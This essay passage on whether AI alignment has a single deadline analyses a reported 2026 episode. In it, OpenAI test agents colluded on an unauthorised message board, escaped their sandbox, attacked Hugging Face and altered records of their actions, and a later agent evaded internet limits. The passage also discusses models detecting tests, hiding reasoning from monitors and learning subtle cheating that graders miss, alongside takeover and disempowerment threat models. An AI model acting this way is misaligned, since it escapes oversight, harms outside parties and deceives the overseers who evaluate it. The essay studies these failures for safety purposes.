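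If developers repeat training and testing until a model passes, a long run of failures should make them more suspicious of the one that finally does. Suppose the tests as a whole miss 5% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, developers will need about two attempts to get a model through the tests, and there is about a 5% chance that it is misaligned. If only one attempt in 20 produces an aligned model, they will need about ten attempts, and the model that passes is about as likely to be misaligned as aligned.

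The calculation assumes that the tests stay equally good. The essay warns that they may get worse, because each round of retraining can favour models that evade them. It suggests that excellent and varied tests might keep working through thousands of rounds, while two or three tests might fail after a handful. An AI might also wait to misbehave until it sees evidence about the date or its situation that testers cannot fake.

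Monitoring an AI after release protects people only if they have a chance to correct its failures. If the AI has a decisive strategic advantage as soon as it starts work, developers must find any problems before then. The essay accepts this kind of limit and predicts that both the training methods and the tests will become less reliable once AIs are substantially better than humans at reasoning, particularly about AI safety. It expresses the hope that by then developers will have trustworthy early AGIs that can do much of the safety research for them.

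The first critical try may then come when people hand over that research. A commenter on *Irretrievability* listed this handover as one of several events that could count as the first critical try, along with the first moment when AIs could take over if they all conspired, and the creation of superintelligence by the AIs doing the research. He thought most of the problem was handing the work to AIs that would really do it well, while avoiding a takeover before then. In the bumpers plan, people can correct those AIs many times before relying on them. A hidden flaw in the AIs' motives could become much harder to correct once they are designing systems that people can't evaluate.

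## What do the failures of 2025 and 2026 show about correcting mistakes?

A plan like Anthropic's bumpers works only if developers notice a failure in time, change something in response, and find that the change keeps working. Anthropic had a small success of this kind in 2025, when it partly fixed cheating by Claude 3.7. The failures of 2026 were a harder test, because AI agents reached computers outside the company that had built them.

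### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another. But some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the trouble came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

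*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI on behalf of METR. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They mainly hoped to learn how to fool the scorer. It made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

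The break-in came at the end of a longer episode. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe four occasions when someone at the company noticed something wrong.

| Warning | OpenAI's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the early July incident are unaware of the message board | Agents gain further access in June |
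| 27 June: staff trace a security alert to one of the tests | Staff on call decide that the test can continue | The agents' activity crashes an internal system on 4 July |
| 5 July: an alert follows the crash | OpenAI rebuilds the system, cancels the agents' credentials and closes the routes it knows about | Tests resume on 7 July, and agents find new routes on 8 July |
| 19 July: another alert | OpenAI stops the tests and, by 25 July, all use of the research model | It finds and shuts down a related version on 29 July |

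The first message dates from 12 May, 68 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI accepts that some of the signs should have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face responded faster, cutting the agents off on 13 July, two days after they broke in, and announcing the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

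OpenAI's fix in early July probably failed in part because it changed the software but not the agents. The company had trained the research model during the weeks when agents had access to the message board and the internet. It later studied a training run that contributed to this model and found that unauthorised communication and probing of the surrounding systems both became more common during training. Training had also reinforced some of the probing. The model may well have already learned to build another message board by the time OpenAI cleared the first one.

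### What OpenAI changed

After July, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

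OpenAI already had much of this protection but hadn't applied it to these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. Both results come from checks OpenAI ran after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

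Nobody outside the company has established whether the changes address the cause. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate how training produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR wants outside researchers to examine both questions after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted companies to give neutral investigators the same access and editorial independence as America's transport accident investigators.

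Soon after the attack, Mowshowitz objected in *AI #178* that OpenAI was presenting it as a problem of weak sandboxes and poor supervision. He thought the real problem was that the models would knowingly do things their users didn't want in order to complete a task. Better containment would reduce the damage, but he expected later models to hide their intentions more carefully. If it works, the new training OpenAI described in August partly answers this objection.

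### September

The Press Trust of India reported in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" that another escape occurred on 20 September, when an agent in a training run evaded a restriction on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had disclosed the incident and announced a broader pause in training. The changes made after July had not kept every agent off the internet, but OpenAI disclosed this escape within days rather than months.

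Other disclosures came more slowly. Agents probed US government websites over the summer, but OpenAI made this public only in September. The Associated Press connected the September pause to those agents. While a company keeps such a case to itself, other developers can't check their own systems for the same fault.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters covered in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". The testing worked, because the company found the fault before customers had the model. The case is less encouraging about OpenAI's ability to correct such faults. In August the company had said it was developing training to keep models within their original task and permissions, and was already building many of its alignment advances into the next generation. If GPT-6.1 Astra received that training, it wasn't enough to prevent the fault.

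### Tests that models recognise

Safety tests are informative only if models behave in them as they would elsewhere. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could detect around half the time that it was being tested. She says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

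Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 10% of all other situations. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will see it misbehave 5% of the time. If they knew what share of the tests it had recognised, they could double that figure to get the true rate. If it recognises 99% of the tests, it will misbehave in only one test out of a thousand, and a developer could easily miss the problem or believe that a recent fix had solved it.

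According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said in a November lecture that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they infer an evaluator is looking for. If so, a model can pass a test by inferring what the test is for.

Reading a model's reasoning is the obvious way to find out. In July, agents altered small parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, but they didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning. The investigators aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning. Rodriguez says that GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading it. That would leave less evidence for OpenAI's new monitoring, which depends heavily on written reasoning.

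### Christiano's warning

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, two months after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking for himself, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He thought the chance would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hoped it would be much lower in practice and stressed that any number was a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

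The Hugging Face attack was part of his evidence. According to the summary that 80,000 Hours published with the lectures, he thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. To get high scores, the agents joined forces, acquired access that nobody had given them, attacked an outside company and gained control of the computers running their tests. The two main things missing, according to the summary, were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely.

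In El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), Christiano also suggests that AI agents could come to see people as obstacles and try to reduce the risk of human interference. They might then prefer the tools people rely on to be hacked, or fewer people to be paying attention. He asks what would happen if the same kind of failure occurred with the AI systems of 2028.

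The agents in the July attack had no ambition to take over, so the attack is better evidence about what agents can do than about what they want. But their lack of interest in people also made them easier to catch. They were so active that they crashed a system, and they described their plans openly in their reasoning. Agents that saw people as obstacles would have had good reason to hide their activity, and OpenAI might have taken longer than 68 days to stop them.

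Christiano's account of training gives another reason to doubt that repairs will last. According to the summary of his lectures, models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A developer can penalise only the cheating it detects. Suppose a successful answer earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and detected cheating earns −1. On a hard task, honest work succeeds 40% of the time. The grader catches subtle cheating 10% of the time, and when the grader misses it, the cheating succeeds 80% of the time. The average reward is then 0.4 for honest work and 0.62 for subtle cheating, so training favours the cheating.

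| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Obvious cheating, which the grader always catches | −1 |
| Honest work | 0.4 |
| Subtle cheating | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62 |

The penalty eliminates obvious cheating, but training still favours subtle cheating over honesty. Honesty becomes the better strategy once the grader catches more than about 22% of subtle cheating. A better grader can therefore solve the problem, but it has to keep improving as models become more skilful. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

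### A more hopeful reading

The same events could show that correction is working. Dangerous behaviour appeared while AI agents could still do only limited damage, and it led a major developer to change its practices at considerable cost. OpenAI says the July incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Christiano describes the harm from this and similar incidents as "very small-scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, though he thinks the same failures could be irreversible in much more powerful systems.

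Some of the agents found the message board, recognised that the others were acting unethically, and refused to join in. Others took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano predicted that people would learn a lot from failures before the first critical try, and the July attack was a large, well-documented failure they could study.

How reassuring this is depends on why the damage was small. Agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI did not detect them until 19 July. If the agents had been willing and able to do something irreversible in those 11 days, OpenAI's correction would have come too late. The new 30-minute rule could make the response much faster, but it applies only after an alert has gone off. One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major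 warning shot and said it might be the last.

### Could fixing small failures make the last one worse?

Even a lasting repair might do harm. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that preventing small failures may let AI grow more powerful before a failure that nobody can prevent. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

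Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure at some point.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that people should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The philosophers find this conclusion highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle, asking anyone who rejects it to say which premise is wrong. They suggest counting something as a failure only if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face was a near miss, and OpenAI's response to it was the kind of safety measure the argument counts against.

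A small example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose the damage from the first failure equals the number of years AI has been advancing. Without safety measures, the chance of failure is 50% a year, so the first failure comes in year 2 on average and does 2 units of damage. If safety measures reduce the chance to 10% every year, the first failure comes in year 10 on average and does 10 units, so the safety measures make the expected damage five times larger. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that AI ever fails is less than 20%, and the expected damage is below 0.4 units.

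Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that safety will outpace danger "Optimistic Optimism", and they give three reasons to doubt it. The first is that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June are an example. The philosophers also think that near-perfect safety requires increasingly fine control, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage at random. Finally, if AI helps with safety as much as it increases the danger, chance fluctuations will sometimes put the danger ahead. These are reasons to think a failure is likely, but they don't make it certain.

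Another reply is that people can learn from failures. The philosophers answer that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb. This assumes that nothing changes between climbs, whereas people who learn from a failure change what they do next. OpenAI changed its monitoring and training after July, which could make later failures rarer. The philosophers have a better answer, which is that there are limits on how quickly organisations apply what they learn. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised messages and internet access in May, but the company had to learn the lesson again in July.

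The second premise is also questionable, because the first failure may be a poor guide to how things go overall. In the philosophers' example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Somebody who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be much bigger. The philosophers accept this, but note that it assumes the later attacks will happen whatever anyone does. If losing the village would make people protect the town, the decision would be harder. They conclude that the effect of AI safety measures in such cases is complicated.

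People could also prepare to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary precautions, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that people know is coming. But they think damage is usually harder to undo than to prevent, and that these measures may delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. They are more sympathetic to measures like handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

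The third premise assumes that AI keeps getting more powerful, as a climber keeps going up. A repair that lets a company continue at full speed is like chalk that helps the climber get higher before falling, particularly if the repair hides a fault in the model instead of removing it. But OpenAI also responded to the failures of 2026 by pausing training and shelving a model. Such measures need not make AI more powerful at its first failure, because they limit its power while people look for the fault. The philosophers' argument therefore doesn't count against these measures, and Cappelen and colleagues list bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from it.

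## Does the gradual spread of AI remove the single deadline?

Most of the arguments so far measure danger by what an AI system can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look instead at how much power people have given it. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they expect its largest effects to take decades, because people will hand over power slowly and can stay in control while they do so. If they are right, there may be no single deadline for solving alignment.

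Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they expect it to change the world about as much as electricity and the internet have. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might soon outgrow human control.

### From a new method to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several stages that are often lumped together as "AI progress". Researchers invent *methods*, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into *applications*, or products that people can use. Individuals and organisations then *adopt* the products. *Diffusion* is the wider process by which adoption grows, and it may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the stages with an example. A language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is an application. Early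 adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and eventually software might become extremely personalised.

Each stage has what the essay calls speed limits. Safety concerns slow diffusion most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, largely because complex models fail in ways that testers don't foresee. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, also enforce caution.

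Organisations are slow to change even when nobody's safety is at stake. Electric power did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. To benefit from it, factory owners had to rebuild their factories around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers. A similar delay may exist for AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

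Developing a product can be slow too. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn from mistakes on the same scale. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that better AI cannot remove some obstacles. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise it are obvious.

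### Many small decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor don't put their case in terms of deadlines, but it leads from slow diffusion to the absence of a single deadline in three steps:

1. An AI system can do great harm only if it has power, such as control of money, machinery or computer networks.
2. It gets that power from many people and organisations, who decide separately how far to trust it.
3. If it misbehaves, they can take the power back before anyone gives it more.

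The essay gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might steal them or ignore traffic laws. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with something important.

Suppose that 1,000 organisations each let an AI run one part of their work, and that 1% of these decisions go badly. There would be ten local failures, which the other organisations could learn from. If humanity instead entrusted everything to one system with a 1% chance of failure, the average loss would be the same, but there would be a 1% chance of losing everything. But spreading out the decisions helps only if the failures stay local. If all 1,000 organisations use the same model, and it behaves well until it has enough power to take over, humanity might not be able to recover from the first visible failure.

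Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception of this kind as an engineering problem. They point out that AI can help detect it and that developers can examine a system's internal workings. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

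Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer *resilience* to solving alignment in advance. Resilience means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than a model trained to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that similar defences would help against a misaligned AI. They would also give each system access only to what its task requires, and add circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They oppose relying on a few approved developers, because a stolen model or a failed alignment technique could then defeat the whole strategy.

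This approach rejects the idea that a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself. Alignment matters most when an AI could get away with misbehaving, and Narayanan and Kapoor want people never to let an AI reach that position. They write in their guide that controlling AI without aligning it needs no scientific breakthrough and doesn't seem particularly hard.

Their confidence depends partly on a prediction that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that existing tests of persuasion don't settle this, because some measured only whether people believed a claim, and others measured whether people would give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. If the prediction is wrong, an AI might talk people out of their precautions.

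The two have since conceded that slow diffusion does not protect against attackers, who can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They point to automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed unaided people for years and are now standard in defence. They admit that governments have neglected resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas the executive alone can order restrictions on AI companies.

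### Do the speed limits hold?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any institution choosing to adopt it. It also argues that hours of use may not measure influence, because an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session.

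The reply also gives a reason to doubt that AI has to earn trust before people rely on it. In 2025 the AI built into the social network X began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update that, according to the reply, nobody had tested. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was restored. This shows that a company can skip the tests Narayanan and Kapoor expect, though the AI was not in charge of anything vital.

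The AI Futures Project observes that teenagers learn to drive within months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades only because current AI learns inefficiently. One commenter thought people might have an unfair advantage, because driving may draw on abilities that evolution already gave them. Even so, the time AI has needed in the past is weak evidence of how long a better learner would need. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects more generally to learning from history, on the grounds that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

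The dispute matters most inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project thinks the adopters that matter are AI companies, the government and the military, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their analysis. An AI company can use a new model for research as soon as it works, without first selling it or waiting for a regulator. The AI Futures Project notes that AI companies already use their latest models in their own work, and quotes Sam Altman as saying that perhaps nothing about advanced AI matters as much as its ability to speed up AI research. These companies face little regulation and are unusually skilled at using AI, so the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity in factories should affect them much less.

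Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that self-improving AI would change their conclusion. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that better design cannot overcome limits outside the system. The incidents of 2026 pose a problem for this view, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in tests and the agent that escaped in September was still in training. They all acted without an organisation first giving them power. One could call a test with access to computers a kind of deployment, but it does not require slow diffusion.

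The attack is also some evidence of resilience, since Hugging Face cut the agents off within two days. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability. It doubts they would stop a superintelligence, just as a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a national intelligence agency. It therefore wants people to prepare for a world in which "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

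### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if the speed limits hold and no AI ever attempts a takeover. This could happen even if every AI does what its owner asks, unlike in Carlsmith's scenario, where uncoordinated AIs seek power for themselves.

According to this argument, institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need them to work, pay taxes and fight. People easily overlook how much this second reason matters because it has always been true. If AI does these things better, institutions can prosper without keeping people healthy, educated or content.

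Wages pay for most of what people buy, and their purchases influence what companies produce. If companies replace workers with AI, people lose income and influence over production. Governments that tax AI companies instead of workers have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. AI could also replace the soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Something similar could happen to culture. Destructive ideologies have always needed living followers, which limits how much harm they can do, but an ideology that spreads among AI systems would not have this limit.

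Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. If the state protects people by giving them an income from AI profits, they become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them. A country that refuses to replace people may fall behind one that doesn't.

This directly challenges the third step above, that people can take power back. Decisions that are each reversible when made may not be reversible together. For example, the first company to replace its managers with AI can rehire them. Years later, its competitors may all have replaced theirs too, and young people may have stopped training for a job they expected to disappear.

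Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people are rich and comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe one, they cannot afford land, energy or food. People in the first situation could easily miss the approach of the second. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

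*Gradual Disempowerment* lists as an open question where the tipping points are beyond which human influence is critically compromised. It thus allows for a point of no return, but one that nobody can date and that people may not recognise when they pass it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event behind it. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

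How likely this is remains very uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues describe incentives and historical parallels, but they do not estimate how strongly AI would weaken any institution. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People could slow that progress if they acted while they still had the influence to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor also take gradual harms seriously, including inequality and the erosion of democracy, but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They are optimistic because they expect people to move into new work, much of it supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push out companies that insist on close supervision. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether supervised AI will be more profitable than unsupervised AI, which nobody yet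 knows for the systems in question.

### What the adoption figures measure

Recent figures on AI adoption seem to support both sides, partly because they measure different things. "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future" (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) discusses the US Census Bureau's survey of firms. "The state of AI in 2026" (McKinsey, August 2026) covers how companies use AI agents and whether they profit from AI. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its CFO ("OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says", Sherwood News), and its revenue run rate has since passed US$40 billion ("ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO", The Business Times).

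| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI (Census) | 18%, November 2025 | 22%, July 2026 |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents (McKinsey) | 27%, 2025 | 40%, 2026 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | over $20 billion, 2025 | over $40 billion, August 2026 |

The Census figure measures how widely AI has spread among firms. It rose by four percentage points in eight months, or about six a year. At that rate, it would take nearly ten more years to reach 80%, although adoption rarely follows a straight line. The figure counts a firm that uses AI to write an occasional email the same as one that has automated most of its work, so it is a poor measure of how much anyone depends on AI.

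McKinsey's figure on agents comes closer to measuring delegation, because agents carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. The figure covers large companies and is self-reported. In the same 2026 survey, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of electricity, which firms bought long before they learned to benefit from it. But the low percentage is not very reassuring about disempowerment, since a company can hand decisions to AI without making any money from it.

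Revenue measures how much customers will pay, which the AI Futures Project considers the simplest sign of how much AI matters to them. OpenAI's revenue roughly doubled while the number of American firms using AI grew by about a fifth, so much of the growth must have come from other sources, such as heavier use by existing customers, sales to consumers and sales abroad. "Annualised" revenue extrapolates a recent period to a full year, so it can be exaggerated after a good month.

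None of these figures shows how much power AI has or whether people could take it back. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. The figures also leave out how AI companies use their own unreleased models, which matters most if the danger comes from automated research.

### No deadline, several, or a hidden one

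The gradual spread of AI removes the single deadline only if AI systems gain no power except what people give them, failures stay small enough to survive, and people can later reverse their decisions. Alignment would then be ongoing work, like aviation safety, and late improvements would still be useful. If a system inside a laboratory could take control of the world without anyone's permission, the deadline would remain even if hospitals and factories adopted AI slowly.

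Narayanan and Kapoor's own resilience programme implies several smaller deadlines. In their 2026 essay, they estimate that openly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most, and urge governments to strengthen their defences in that time. Suppose a leading model learns in March to find flaws in hospital software, and anyone can download a model with the same ability in September. Hospitals would have six months to repair the flaws. Missing that deadline could do great harm, but people would survive to prepare for the next one. Power grids and companies that make synthetic DNA would face similar deadlines. Meeting them would require software repairs and better screening of DNA orders, but not a solution to alignment.

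The deadline is hidden if people gradually lose the ability to reverse course as institutions stop needing them. Suppose taxes on people's work and spending provide 90% of a government's revenue, and this share falls by five percentage points a year as taxes on AI profits replace it. Citizens can force a change of course until the share drops to a critical level, which is known only to be somewhere between 50% and 10%. The point of no return therefore comes between year 8 and year 16. If reform takes five years, citizens must start by year 3 to be certain of finishing in time, when they still provide 75% of the revenue and may see no sign of trouble. If research showed that the critical level was between 40% and 30%, they could wait until year 5.

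## What do the year 2000 bug and carbon budgets teach about deadlines?

People facing a hidden deadline do not know how long they have, but programmers in the 1990s knew to the second when the year 2000 bug would take effect. A carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide people can emit before the planet passes a given temperature, falls between the two. Both the bug and carbon budgets have a long record, and writers have used both in arguments about AI.

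### A fault with a known date

In the early 1960s, memory for an IBM 7094 computer cost around a dollar a byte, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Programmers saved space by writing years with two digits, so that 67 meant 1967. Few expected their programs to still be in use at the end of the century, but many were, and these could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. To find the age of someone born in 1960, such a program subtracts 60 from the last two digits of the current year, which gives 39 in 1999 and −60 in 2000.

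Programs that handled future dates failed before 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes an insurer that sent out renewals for cover from 1996 to 1900. ("Y2K" means "year 2000".) In 1992, a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

In September 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a guide for federal agencies. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) describes the deadline as immovable and the problem as massive but "not technically challenging". The work went roughly as follows:

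1. **Inventory.** Agencies listed all their systems, including telephone exchanges and the equipment that runs buildings. Only half of the 24 largest had finished assessing their systems by the end of August 1997.
2. **Triage.** They decided which systems they had to repair, which they should repair, and which could wait.
3. **Repair.** The thorough method was to expand every year to four digits. A cheaper one, called windowing, had the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. A program repaired this way would fail again in 2020.
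4. **Testing.** Staff moved the clocks forward and watched what happened. GAO expected this stage to take over a year and perhaps more than half the money.
5. **Contingency plans.** Formal testing usually finds only 80% to 90% of software errors, so agencies also prepared to do essential work by hand.

The tests found serious faults. Thomas reports that when the carmaker Chrysler set a factory's clocks to 31 December 1999, the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish utility did the same with the computers at a nuclear reactor, and the reactor shut down. At London's Millennium Dome, a test produced so many errors that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them.

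The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the year 2000 bug, including over $8 billion by the federal government. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion for worldwide spending, but warns that the evidence for it is poor.

The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), found that the date change caused hundreds of computer problems but no serious disruption. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay to $50 million in payments from Medicare, the US health programme for older people, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Thomas also reports 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, and describes a worse failure in Britain that went unnoticed at first. Hospital software miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women, so women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told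 they needed no further tests.

### Success or overspending?

People should expect a quiet New Year both if the repairs worked and if there was never much danger. The economist W. Brian Arthur made fun of this ambiguity in Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000). In his parable, a German town hires rat preventers at great expense before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the town's leaders complain that they paid for nothing.

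We can test whether the spending on the year 2000 bug was necessary by looking at those who spent little or nothing. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) points out that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and that the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, as did many small businesses and schools elsewhere. In November 1999 a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year, but neither country suffered noticeably. Quiggin, an economist, concludes that most of the money was wasted. He thinks organisations should have repaired their critical systems and otherwise followed a policy of "fix on failure", dealing with faults as they appeared.

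Thomas, who led international Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte, replies that countries that started late benefited from the work of those that started early. Suppliers had already corrected their products, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. The Senate Special Committee adds that some countries did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, while others turned their clocks back as a temporary fix. According to Deseret News, the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people abroad were too embarrassed to report their problems.

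Quiggin answered some of this. If safety required checking vast numbers of individual devices, checks in America could not have protected Italy. And if Italy could safely wait for others to do the work, Australia could have waited too. This is a fair criticism of Australia's policy, but not of the whole world's, because somebody had to correct the products and develop the tools first.

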